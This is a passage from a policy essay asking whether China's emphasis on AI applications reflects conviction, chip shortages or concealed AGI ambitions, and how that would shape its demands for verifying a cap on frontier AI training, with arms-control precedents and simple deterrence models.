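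A government can reject that belief without dismissing AGI. It may think AGI is possible but distant, or that cheaper systems in wide use will matter more. It may also want AGI badly and lack the chips to build it. Governments in these positions produce similar policy documents, but they would react very differently to a rival's training runs.

### Three explanations for the official emphasis

The first explanation is that China's leaders really think the country that uses AI most widely will come out ahead. The second is that they would compete for the lead in frontier training if they had enough advanced chips, and they promote applications because that is what they can do well. The third is that they are already aiming for AGI but play it down, perhaps to avoid provoking tighter American export controls.

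| | Conviction | Constraint | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where scarce chips go | To many users in many industries | To the best laboratories, as far as supplies allow | To a few protected projects |
| If chips become plentiful | Wider use of AI, with modest growth in training | Much larger training runs | Existing projects grow, perhaps openly |
| If a rival announces AGI | An effort to copy it and put it to use | Alarm and a scramble for chips | Alarm and faster work on existing projects |

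All three could be partly true, and different officials may support the same policy for different reasons. A shortage can also change what people believe, since those who can't win one contest have a motive to decide that another matters more.

### How little the silence proves

The AI+ Opinions do not mention AGI, but a calculation with invented numbers shows that this omission does little to establish which of the three explanations is right. Suppose the explanations start out equally likely, and that a government acting from conviction would publish a programme like AI+ without mentioning AGI 80 per cent of the time, a constrained government 70 per cent, and a government hiding its ambitions 80 per cent. The figure for constraint is slightly lower because such a government might name AGI to rally its scientists.

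Because the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out, and the new probability of each explanation is its own likelihood divided by the sum of all three:

- Conviction: 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.35
- Constraint: 0.7 ÷ 2.3 = 0.30
- Presentation: 0.8 ÷ 2.3 = 0.35

Each explanation started at 0.33, so the silence has barely moved them.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, warned against reading too much into the focus on applications. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, a transcript from January 2026, he says that the AI+ document does not mention AGI or chips, but that this does not mean the government fails to understand their importance, only that it puts more weight on diffusion. He was wrong about chips, which the document does cover, but his general point is sound.

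### How the state has spent its money

Spending is better evidence, because money or chips put into one project can't be used for another. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer, who thought China was racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who didn't. Much of the Skeptic's case was that the state had spread its resources thinly. A national AI "megaproject" cost only about $300 million and funded dozens of small research projects. A later funding round from the industry ministry included AGI alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and the projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips.

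The larger sums are spread widely too, or go to semiconductors. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay on Chinese industrial policy, gives the size of the national AI fund. The other figures here come from ChinaTalk.

| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China programme, January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | Chips, data and algorithms, but also robots, biomanufacturing and new materials |
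| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | The AI industry, with provinces adding their own money |
| Third round of the semiconductor "Big Fund" | $47 billion | Chip manufacturing in China |

The chip fund is nearly six times the size of the AI fund. This is consistent with the view that Beijing focuses on applications because it lacks chips, not because it discounts AGI, since a government that wanted AGI would have to solve the chip problem first. But Beijing would want its own chips for phones, cars and missiles even if it had no interest in AGI.

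Local incentives favour applications more clearly. Hangzhou is home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, so its government would be well placed to support AGI development if it wanted to. The city pays companies 1 million yuan for releasing a model as open source and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. It also issues vouchers, worth up to $1.1 million each, that cover up to 60 per cent of the cost of renting computing power. A voucher of that size would help a start-up a great deal but cover very little of the cost of a frontier training run.

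Regulators have also made companies wait. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but could not release it to the public until months later, after the internet regulator had finished its rules and granted a licence. A government that thought every month counted would probably have let Baidu release it sooner.

Several analysts have concluded from this kind of evidence that China is competing for something other than AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of a race between the United States and China powerful but misleading, because China's strategy puts long-term development first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI in physical products. According to American Affairs, Beijing may have made a "sincere and potentially well-founded judgment"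 about where the benefits of AI will end up.

Brookings and American Affairs both qualify the argument, though. Brookings attributes China's approach partly to necessity. According to American Affairs, the central government hasn't settled on a single path and is supporting several at once. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds that officials want forms of AI that they can monitor and steer. A leader could prefer applications for that reason without having a view on whether they will decide the contest.

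Some of the Skeptic's evidence is now out of date. In early 2025 the Skeptic could say that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, and that the country's chips were scattered across small, underused sites. By September 2026 a homegrown cluster of that size was running. ChinaTalk had proposed that a radical concentration of resources, together with a change in tone, would be a sign that China had begun to race. One cluster is a step toward such concentration, but it falls far short of a national project.

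### April 2023 and the 15th Five-Year Plan

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence") and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk describes this as the first use of the term by China's top leaders. The term can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks without necessarily matching people at them.

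A *People's Daily* article a couple of months later used the milder meaning. It referred to the Politburo meeting, contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI, and described the general kind as still in its early stages. The leaders may have been thinking of chatbots, but they almost certainly knew the stronger meaning, because the foreign companies whose products had prompted the discussion talked about it constantly.

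That ambiguity is harder to maintain for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026. One sentence encourages working on several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The next calls for developing general-purpose large models alongside models for particular industries. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that the drafters must mean something other than general-purpose models by *tongyong rengong zhineng*, because they have a separate term for those. The argument is persuasive, but it establishes only that AGI is now an official research subject, not that it has a high priority.

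The plan's verbs are a better guide to priority:

| Subject | What the plan asks for |
|---|---|
| Chips, machine tools, basic software and similar technologies | "Extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs |
| AI+ initiative | Full implementation, and the "commanding heights" of industrial applications |
| AGI | Exploring paths towards it |
| Very large computing clusters | Studying the case for building them |
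| Brain-inspired general intelligence | Building systems, as one item under brain science |

Chinese planners choose such verbs carefully. "Exploring" commits nobody to a result, so an official could technically satisfy the plan by spending five years studying the case for a cluster. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures the capability of AI models. The closest is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which the plan aims to raise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent.

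The position on clusters has already become firmer. In October 2026 Xinhua quoted a five-year plan for the communications industry that calls for the orderly deployment of clusters with 10,000, 100,000 or more chips. This goes beyond studying the idea, although the national plan doesn't say how large a "very large" cluster is. The Xinhua report presents such clusters as part of a national computing network that will help merge digital technology with the real economy.

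### City programmes and the argument that Beijing wants both

Johnson's case that AGI has been in Chinese policy from the start appears in Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. It rests partly on local programmes, which began well before the new five-year plan:

- 2020: Beijing's city government and national ministries back a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.
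- May 2023: Beijing adopts measures on shared computing power, training data, large models and "new paths" to AGI.
- December 2023: Inner Mongolia holds a competition for AGI applications that attracts more than 120 companies.
- 2023 to 2025: Anhui province runs a three-year AGI plan, and a related competition involves more than 300 teams.
- April 2025: Shanghai starts an AGI programme covering robots, science, spatial reasoning, groups of AI systems and brain-inspired methods.

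The strongest evidence on this list is the Beijing institute, whose task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. Its director, Zhu Songchun, has also defended the AI+ policy as a way to free workers from repetitive tasks, so he evidently sees no conflict between that policy and the institute's work.

The competitions are much weaker evidence. A contest in which hundreds of teams propose applications is better suited to finding uses for a chatbot than to pursuing human-level intelligence. The Beijing measures also list medicine, finance, city administration and self-driving cars as uses. In many of these local documents, "general-purpose AI" would be at least as good a translation as "AGI".

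The article's larger claim is that Beijing is fusing frontier research with diffusion. On this account, applications bring in revenue and political support, while frontier research provides technology that foreigners can't take away. The two goals therefore strengthen each other, and it is a mistake to ask which one Beijing has chosen. The article is right that the documents contain both, as the five-year plan shows. It also exposes a weakness in the case for conviction, since Beijing's interest in applications is not evidence that it doesn't want AGI.

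But the article interprets too much as AGI policy. It treats the AI+ targets for smart devices and agents as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark, although a phone with an AI assistant could count towards them. By that standard, almost any AI policy would be AGI policy. The article also translates a phrase from Xi's April 2025 speech as "seize the decisive opportunity", but the Chinese phrase is about getting in early and contains no word for "decisive".

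### What company heads mean by AGI

Chinese company heads are much more open about AGI than officials are, but they don't agree with one another. These statements come from ChinaTalk, Jamestown Foundation and Qian:

| Company | Head or founder | View of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | "Our destination is AGI" |
| Alibaba | Wu Yongming | AGI is certain, and the ultimate goal is superintelligence |
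| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | The only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years |
| Z.ai | Zhang Peng | A "brain" gains hands and feet and learns from acting in the world |
| Baidu | Robin Li | Today's best AI is far from AGI, and nobody knows how to reach it |
| Huawei | Ren Zhengfei | China should concentrate on practical development problems |

Some of this is advertising. Zhang gave his interview shortly before Z.ai sold shares to the public. Wu, however, pledged in early 2025 that Alibaba would spend more than 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware in three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade. At that time he still described AGI as the ultimate goal. By September the goal had become superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

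Wu wants AGI for entirely economic reasons. He expects it to have more than 80 per cent of human capabilities, and he points out that wages make up about half of world GDP, so a company that achieved AGI would create the world's largest industry. Graylin and colleagues found a similar outlook at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where Chinese laboratories defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several.

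An economic view of AI is compatible with an interest in AGI. China's workforce is shrinking, so a government that cared only about growth would have strong reason to want machines that can do most human work. It would discount AGI only if it thought that AGI was a long way off, or that ordinary AI could deliver most of the same gains.

Many Chinese scientists also expect to reach AGI by a different route. American laboratories increasingly hope that AI will write the code and run the experiments that produce better AI, in a loop that could move very fast. Qian describes a slower Chinese version of the loop. A model first learns from text, images and sound, and learns to predict how the world will respond to its actions. A robot then acts in the world, and the results become training data for the model. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered this line of research in China in the 1980s,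 describes AI learning first from people, then from virtual worlds and finally from the physical world.

If these scientists are right, the robots in Chinese factories and training centres are both applications and AGI research. The data collection centre in Zigong that ordered UBTECH's humanoids could serve either purpose. Qian thinks the state probably supports robots because of the falling birth rate, rather than to get self-improving machines. That seems likely, but the purchase orders can't confirm it, because they would look the same under either motive.

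Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, has also considered AGI. According to Qian, he expects an AGI to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. Three months after the lecture, he discussed systems that use the results of their actions to refine their behaviour. This weakens Toner's inference that the choice of an old-school lecturer showed little interest in newer developments, because Zheng may have told the Politburo a good deal about AGI without talking about chatbots.

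### How much the chip shortage explains

Chinese companies have far less money for computing than their American rivals. Brookings gives the American figure for 2026, and the Chinese figures are yearly averages of the pledges that ChinaTalk reports.

| Spender | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, together | 2026 | $650 billion |
| Bank of China programme | Five years from 2025 | $28 billion |
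| Alibaba | Three years from 2025 | $17.5 billion |

The four American companies each plan to spend about $163 billion on average, roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. The table leaves out ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei and the state telecom companies, and a dollar buys more construction in China, but no plausible correction for these would close the gap.

The chips are worse as well. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's were about two generations behind the leading international ones, and one described them as "less than H100", referring to an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei makes up for this by connecting more of them, and at the conference it presented a system of 8,192 chips that works as a single computer.

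Connecting many chips creates its own problems. Xinhua describes a China Mobile site in Inner Mongolia with about 20,000 AI chips. The chips come from different makers, and their software doesn't naturally work together. One failed chip or delayed data transfer can spoil an entire large training run. The site's longest uninterrupted run is 22 days, which Xinhua calls advanced for the industry. Customers have used the site for an oil industry model, campus assistants and a model that grades pasture grass.

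Chinese laboratories still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's much newer Blackwell chips, which they use through partners outside China. Washington can put pressure on those partners, so the laboratories could lose this access during a long race.

The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. According to Brookings, DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and agent tasks, probably with far less computing power. American models have improved since then, but the best Chinese ones are still only months behind. Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot AI, said at Davos that her company had built a comparable model with 1 per cent of the leading laboratories' resources. American companies partly attribute this progress to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Brookings thinks distillation explains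 only some of it, because Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations.

The shortage of chips explains why China doesn't lead at the frontier and why its companies care so much about efficiency. It explains the state's own choices less well. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, a chip well ahead of Huawei's, Beijing restricted imports to protect its domestic chip industry. This is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment, because a government that was desperate for frontier computing power and lacked only the chips should have bought as many as it could.

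The illustrative calculation can include the import restrictions. Suppose that a government acting from conviction would restrict the imports 60 per cent of the time, a constrained one 20 per cent, and one hiding its ambitions 40 per cent. Multiplying these by the earlier likelihoods and dividing by the new total gives 0.51 for conviction, 0.15 for constraint and 0.34 for presentation, so this one decision shifts the probabilities much more than all the silence about AGI did.

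This result depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure. A constrained government with a longer horizon might refuse the chips to end its dependence on Washington before a race it expected in the 2030s. If the figure for constraint is 50 per cent instead of 20, the probability of constraint goes back up to 0.30. The import limits are stronger evidence against Beijing being in a hurry than against its wanting AGI.

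Qian suggests that the shortage has also shaped what Chinese researchers believe. China is badly placed if computing power decides who builds AGI, but if robots and physical data matter more, its factories become an advantage and it has time to improve its chips. American laboratories, which have plenty of chips and less manufacturing, favour a theory in which chips are decisive. Both sides may be sincere, but Chinese researchers might change their views if the shortage ends.

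### Whether Beijing is hiding its ambitions

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang promised that China would not "blindly follow trends" or compete internationally without restraint. ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses such official modesty as diplomacy, saying Beijing didn't want to frighten American policymakers further. This is hard to refute, since a successful deception would leave little trace in public documents.

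The focus on applications seems unlikely, though, to be an attempt to hide an interest in AGI, because official documents mention AGI openly. The Politburo mentioned it in 2023, and the legislature put it in a published plan in 2026. Wu also talks about superintelligence in public, and a government worried about foreign attention could have asked him to use a different term.

Even if Beijing isn't hiding an interest in AGI, it could still be hiding an AGI project. But such a project would need many good chips, and the best ones available to Chinese laboratories are in other countries. No sensible security official would put a secret project in a foreign data centre that Washington might be able to close. So it would have to use domestic chips or imported ones already in China, and taking tens of thousands of them from companies that badly need them would be hard to hide.

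There is better evidence of concealment in the other direction. Qian finds researchers at state-backed laboratories using the language of AI+ to justify work aimed at AGI. In September 2025, for example, the Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that trains on records of its own work. The system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. AI researchers in California would probably call this an early form of self-improving AI, but the institute linked it to the state's targets for AI adoption. MiniMax, which many of its Chinese competitors regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code.

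Qian doesn't accuse these laboratories of deliberate deception, because automating code is useful whatever one thinks of AGI. But they have an obvious reason to describe their work in terms that will attract official funding. In a small example at Davos, the moderator asked Moonshot's Zhang what she thought of a policy that did not mention AGI, which her chief executive considers the only thing worth doing. She replied by describing China's manufacturing, retail market and robotaxis.

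So foreign analysts can't judge how advanced Chinese research is by counting references to AGI. China's leaders may have the same difficulty if the reports they receive describe everything as an application.

### Leaders, ministries, security services and companies

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "China" as a single actor.

| Actor | Public record on AGI | Explanation it fits best |
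|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Two brief endorsements, in 2023 and 2026, and no sign of a crash programme | Conviction, with AGI as a long-term option |
| Economic ministries | Targets for use, datasets and pilot sites | Conviction |
| City governments | AGI programmes that mostly reward applications | Conviction, with some following of fashion |
| Security services and armed forces | Very little | Unknown |
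| Leading AI companies | Open ambition at several, doubt at others | Constraint |

Local leaders have little reason to gamble on AGI. According to Graylin, their superiors judge them on jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A robot factory helps with at least two of these within a mayor's term, whereas a laboratory that might produce AGI in ten years would do so after the mayor had left office.

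The line between companies and the state is becoming less clear. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, although hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Graylin reports that by July 2026 the state held a stake in DeepSeek, which has no conventional business model, and that investors expected long-term government support. The state therefore owns part of a company whose founder says he is building AGI. It may have bought the stake to control a national champion or share in the prestige, rather than because it agrees with him.

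The largest gap in the evidence is what the security services think. Xi has told the armed forces to judge modernisation by combat power, and by that standard a decisive lead in AI would matter a great deal. If anyone in Beijing is seriously planning for an American AGI, that person probably works in a security body that doesn't publish its plans. The gap matters because these officials would have a large say in any agreement on inspections.

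### Official language since the AI advances of 2026

AI became much more capable during 2026. If China's leaders took AGI more seriously as a result, they might be expected to change their vocabulary. They had one opportunity in September, when Xi visited Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and that the White House announced both leaders had agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".

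The Chinese account was cooler. Beijing could have adopted the language of superintelligence without giving anything up, but it chose not to. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson says that China respects the American choice of term and that AI is still developing. The Chinese list of results from the summit, as the Hong Kong China News Agency reported it, still refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

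The language of economic policy has hardly changed either. On 3 November the NDRC said that applications should drive technological innovation during the new five-year plan. A *People's Daily* column on 16 November described computing power as a base for a leap in "intelligent productive forces". The newspaper, still using Marx's terms, went on to treat computing services as a way to speed up changes in the relations of production.

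In the same month, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, working with its Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Xinhua's review of the month's AI news gave the result one paragraph in a section about the spread of AI into industry, after coverage of 34 smart factories and the popularity of Chinese open-source models abroad. Neither the placement nor the tone suggests that editors had instructions to treat the result as a warning of what American laboratories might do next.

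The language about danger has changed more. On 16 November an article in the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The article did not call for slowing AI development, and it may express the journal's own view rather than a new policy.

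Even so, people who expected AI to behave like electricity would not warn of an intelligence explosion. The article and Xi's July remarks about loss of control suggest that at least part of the Party now takes the danger of very powerful AI seriously, while the economic ministries carry on with their pilot bases. jacquesthibs sees a similar halfway position among the companies' leaders, who increasingly expect AGI and talk openly about AI that improves itself, though few seem to expect a superintelligence far beyond human abilities.

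### Evidence that would separate the explanations

China's decisions about chips might show more clearly than future official statements, which will probably not settle the matter, whether Beijing focuses on applications out of conviction or because it lacks chips. According to Graylin, US congressional projections have China making its own equivalent of the H200 in 2028. If those chips then go mainly to cloud services, factories and hospitals, that will support the explanation based on conviction. If the state reserves most of them for one or two enormous training runs, that will suggest that only the shortage had prevented such runs.

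Foreign governments could learn something sooner from the 100,000-chip cluster already in operation. Its workload over several months would show whether its operator mainly trains new models or runs existing ones. Outsiders can't easily observe the workload, but a Chinese laboratory that trained a frontier model there would probably want to announce it.

Changes in how Beijing treats its own officials and companies would also help show whether it takes AGI seriously. A capability target in a national plan, with a deadline and a responsible ministry, would be much stronger evidence than another instruction to explore. So would exempting a few laboratories from licensing, or judging the mayor of Hangzhou by DeepSeek's models instead of by jobs and taxes.

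Evidence that the focus on applications is a matter of presentation would consist of things that don't fit the public accounts, such as large numbers of chips that no company admits to using, leading researchers who stop publishing, or electricity going to a site with no known customers. None of these would be conclusive on its own, since armies and intelligence agencies also buy computers for ordinary purposes. But if several turned up together while official speeches continued to praise smart factories, the speeches would deserve much less trust.

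## Would a state that sees AI as an economic engine ask for less verification?

The inference that a growth-minded Chinese government would demand less proof of American compliance with a limit on frontier training rests on four premises:

1. China's official descriptions of AI as an engine of growth express what its leaders believe.
2. Leaders who believe this expect only a small loss if a rival trains a forbidden model in secret.
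3. A government that expects a small loss can accept a lower detection probability, meaning a lower chance of discovering a violation in time to respond.
4. A government that can accept a lower detection probability will make looser demands in negotiations.

China's spending, chip policy and official language only partly support the first premise. The other three premises could be false even if the first is true. Arms control provides a standard and some simple mathematics for testing them.

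### How good verification has to be

No inspection system catches every breach of a treaty, so governments have to decide which breaches they can tolerate missing. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, proposed a test in hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles. His test, which Hafemeister quotes in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, was that the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant breach in time to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

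Verification that passes this test is adequate, or "effective", as American officials call it. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes the United States using much the same test in the past. It adds that judging whether another country has complied is essentially political, because some doubt nearly always remains.

The test allows for real violations. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly broke the treaty on missile defences, but Hafemeister does not consider it militarily significant, because it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. A more embarrassing case arose under the INF Treaty in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a type listed in the treaty. The United States then learned for the first time that three Eastern European countries had a total of 72 of these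 missiles, and it accused the Soviet Union of bad faith and a probable violation. But the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the American government still concluded in 1993 that the treaty had strengthened Western security.

In 1992 the secretary of state, James Baker, added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk. Such a standard would be useful for AI, since a developer could slightly exceed a training limit many times and learn a lot from the results.

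The best argument for expecting a growth-minded government to ask for less verification is that its view of AI would influence which violations it considered significant. Officials who think of AI as something like electricity might not worry much about a training run at twice the permitted size, while those who expect AI to start improving itself might treat the same run as an emergency.

### When a government would accept the risk

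A simple model makes the third premise more precise. Let a be the chance that the rival cheats, p the chance of catching it in time, L the loss if nobody catches it, and G the government's net gain from the agreement before it allows for undetected cheating. The expected loss from undetected cheating is a(1 − p)L. The government accepts the agreement if that is no more than the gain:

a(1 − p)L ≤ G

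Dividing both sides by aL and rearranging gives the lowest detection probability it can accept:

p ≥ 1 − G/(aL)

In the table, the rival has a 20 per cent chance of cheating, so a = 0.2. The units for gains and losses are arbitrary.

| Government's view | L | G | Lowest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training would be disastrous | 1,000 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Secret training would do moderate harm | 100 | 10 | 0.50 |
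| Secret training would do little harm | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate harm, but little gain from the cap | 100 | 2 | 0.90 |

The first three rows support the inference. If the loss falls from 1,000 to 100 and nothing else changes, the government can accept a 50 per cent chance of detection instead of 95 per cent. At a loss of 50, it would sign without any verification, because the expected loss (0.2 × 50) is no greater than the gain.

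The fourth row reverses the result. This government expects the same moderate loss as the one in the second row, but it gains only 2 from the agreement, so it has less reason to put up with cheating and needs a 90 per cent chance of detection. In general, caring less about AGI lowers the required chance of detection only if it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the gain. If both fall to a tenth, the requirement stays the same.

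A government focused on growth could easily gain little from a cap. It doesn't much fear the American models that the cap would prevent, and it may worry that the cap will hold back its own economy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the states signing an agreement would expect unrestricted AI to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth. Baker and colleagues link China's retreat from stricter safety proposals to a domestic argument that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". For anyone who accepts that argument, a cap is harmful even if every country obeys it.

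But the gain could also be large, since much of the AI+ initiative could continue under a cap on training. The gain also depends on the level of the cap. A cap at the size of the largest American training runs would not constrain Chinese developers until they reached it, and would give them time to close the American lead, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts at around seven months. A much lower cap would stop larger training runs in both countries and could leave China behind. So without knowing the terms of a cap, we can't tell whether a growth-minded government would gain much from it.

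A government that gains little from an agreement might lose interest in it rather than ask for stricter inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this possibility in its model of a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower. Both must pay for monitoring, and each will join only if its gain from cooperation covers the cost. Monitoring therefore can't exceed what the less willing country will pay for, but it must be enough to deter the country more tempted to cheat, which could easily be the other one.

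### What the rival stands to gain from cheating

The analysis so far assumes a fixed 20 per cent chance of cheating, but that chance depends partly on the rival's own calculations. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes a 1961 warning by the strategist Fred Iklé that the risk of discovery alone does not deter a violator. The violator must also fear that it will lose more from the victim's reaction than it gains from the violation.

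Let V be what the rival gains if it cheats without being caught, and S the penalty if it is caught. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)V − pS. If this is zero or less, a rival that acts on such calculations has no reason to cheat, which gives a second condition:

p ≥ V/(V + S)

If the gain from cheating and the penalty for being caught are both 100, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a rival. If the rival comes to believe that the gain is 900 and the penalty stays at 100, the chance of detection has to rise to 90 per cent.

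V, the chance that the United States cheats, doesn't depend on China's beliefs about AI. If American officials think that the first country to build AGI will have a decisive advantage, they will be more tempted to cheat, and Chinese officials will have reason to expect it. Suppose this raises the chance of American cheating from 20 to 80 per cent. A Chinese government with a loss of 100 and a gain of 10 would then need a detection probability of 0.875 instead of 0.5, even though its own view of AI hasn't changed.

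American fear of AI could have the opposite effect, because a government that expected to lose control of its own secret model would see less benefit in building one. But it might build one anyway because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, the benefits of more capable AI may go mostly to its developers while everyone shares the risk of catastrophe.

A low chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating. In Gan's illustrative example, each country gains 0.7 by cheating successfully and loses 1.5 if the other catches it, so the required detection probability is about 32 per cent (0.7 divided by the sum of 0.7 and 1.5). A country that cheated anyway would then get away with it 68 per cent of the time. Another government could accept that risk if it were confident that the rival's leaders would make the same calculation. To cut the chance of successful cheating to 10 per cent, it would need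 about six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what either country in the example would pay.

The penalty also has to be credible. In Gan's model, the victim punishes cheating by restarting its own AI development, which it will do only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added expense and danger. In the example, the position is worth 1.2 and the expense and danger total 0.8, so the victim restarts. But the 1.2 assumes that the victim values strategic control at 4. If it valued control at 2, the position would be worth only 0.6, and it would do better to stay paused.

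Seeing AI as an economic engine could increase the need for verification. If China's leaders care little about who leads at the frontier, American leaders may doubt that China would respond to cheating by starting an expensive race. The penalty S is then smaller, so deterring the United States requires a higher probability of detection. If the gain from cheating is 100, for example, reducing the penalty from 100 to 25 raises the required probability from 0.5 to 0.8. China could threaten something else, such as restrictions on trade, but it would have to make that threat believable too.

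Negotiators can also reduce V by making cheating less useful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the stability of an agreement depends on how much a country improves its chance of winning the race by breaking it first. Some designs would make it hard for a cheat to build a large lead. A rule that kept chips in small, poorly connected groups, for example, would force a cheat to rewire its data centres before starting a large run. Both governments could then accept a lower chance of detecting cheating, whatever they thought about AGI.

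### Would a secret model do a growth-minded state much harm?

The second premise is plausible because secrecy limits a model's economic value. A technology raises national productivity when thousands of firms use it, and a government can't give thousands of firms a forbidden model without somebody noticing. The government might pass the model off as a lawful one, or use it secretly to design chips and medicines and sell only the products. But it would probably still give up many of the gains that a growth-minded rival cares about.

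The premise is weaker on access, because Chinese companies have learned from published research and from the outputs of American models, and a secret model would give them neither.

An economic lead can also compound. If secret models eventually allowed one economy to grow two percentage points a year faster than another, its size relative to its rival would rise by 22 per cent over ten years and 49 per cent over twenty. Leaders who judge AI by its effect on growth should care about such a lead at least as much as those who judge it by tests of intelligence.

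Economic strength also supports military strength. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out the usual argument for it, which is that AGI would do most or all human work and so speed up economic and technological progress, and that a massive lead in both would become a military lead. China's leaders already want their armed forces to use AI, so they have reason to worry about a rival doing the same with better models.

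Some military uses of AI, such as cyberattack, don't require a strong economy. As Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*, states want to avoid costly military competition over technologies that have both civilian and military applications, but don't want to restrict valuable civilian uses. A government may sincerely see a language model as a productivity tool and still be vulnerable to someone else using a better one as a weapon.

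The largest problem for the second premise is that Nitze's test requires detecting a violation in time to respond, and AI that speeds up AI research could make that time very short. In Gan's scenario, a country developing AI at full speed takes 18 months to get from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. If an inspector uncovered the project at the halfway point, other countries would have about three months to respond, which would be enough by the standards of a missile treaty but perhaps not for AI.

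The time available to detect a violation also shrinks as a pause goes on, even if everyone complies. Gan assumes that countries keep adding chips and that their computing power doubles every six months, so a project that broke the pause later could move faster. The table combines Gan's estimates of how long a cheating follower would take to catch up with a paused leader with a hypothetical inspection system. That system has the same chance of finding an ongoing violation each month and takes ten months on average to find one.

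| When the cheating starts | Time to catch the leader | Chance of detection before then |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 70% |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 58% |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 44% |

The inspectors are equally good in the first and last rows, but a government that needed a 50 per cent chance of detection would be satisfied at the start and not two years later. China would be more worried about cheating by the leader, for which Gan simply assumes a response time of 12 months. That time could shrink for the same reason.

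Defenders of the second premise can reply that a country that falls behind can catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that losing an AI race would be much less frightening if the winner couldn't dominate everyone else, because the losers might eventually catch up. China's record offers some support for this, since its best models have stayed within months of the American ones despite a severe shortage of chips. A government with that experience could reasonably expect to survive being a few months behind.

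But catching up may take longer than the size of the gap suggests. In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, the follower gets about 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. The leader's secrecy would reduce it further. A country that had obeyed the cap would also have to restart its own large training runs before it could begin to catch up.

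The answer therefore depends largely on strategic decisiveness, the degree to which a lead in AI would give one state a lasting and overwhelming advantage over others. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The follower gains nothing by cheating if only the final milestone matters, but it may gain a great deal if it could use its temporary lead to disable the leader's defences.

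A state's belief in diffusion doesn't settle how much verification it would ask for. It can think, with good historical reasons, that a lead in inventing a technology rarely lasts, and still fear what a hostile state could do in the months before others catch up. It can also have a separate fear of losing control of AI.

### The cost of letting inspectors in

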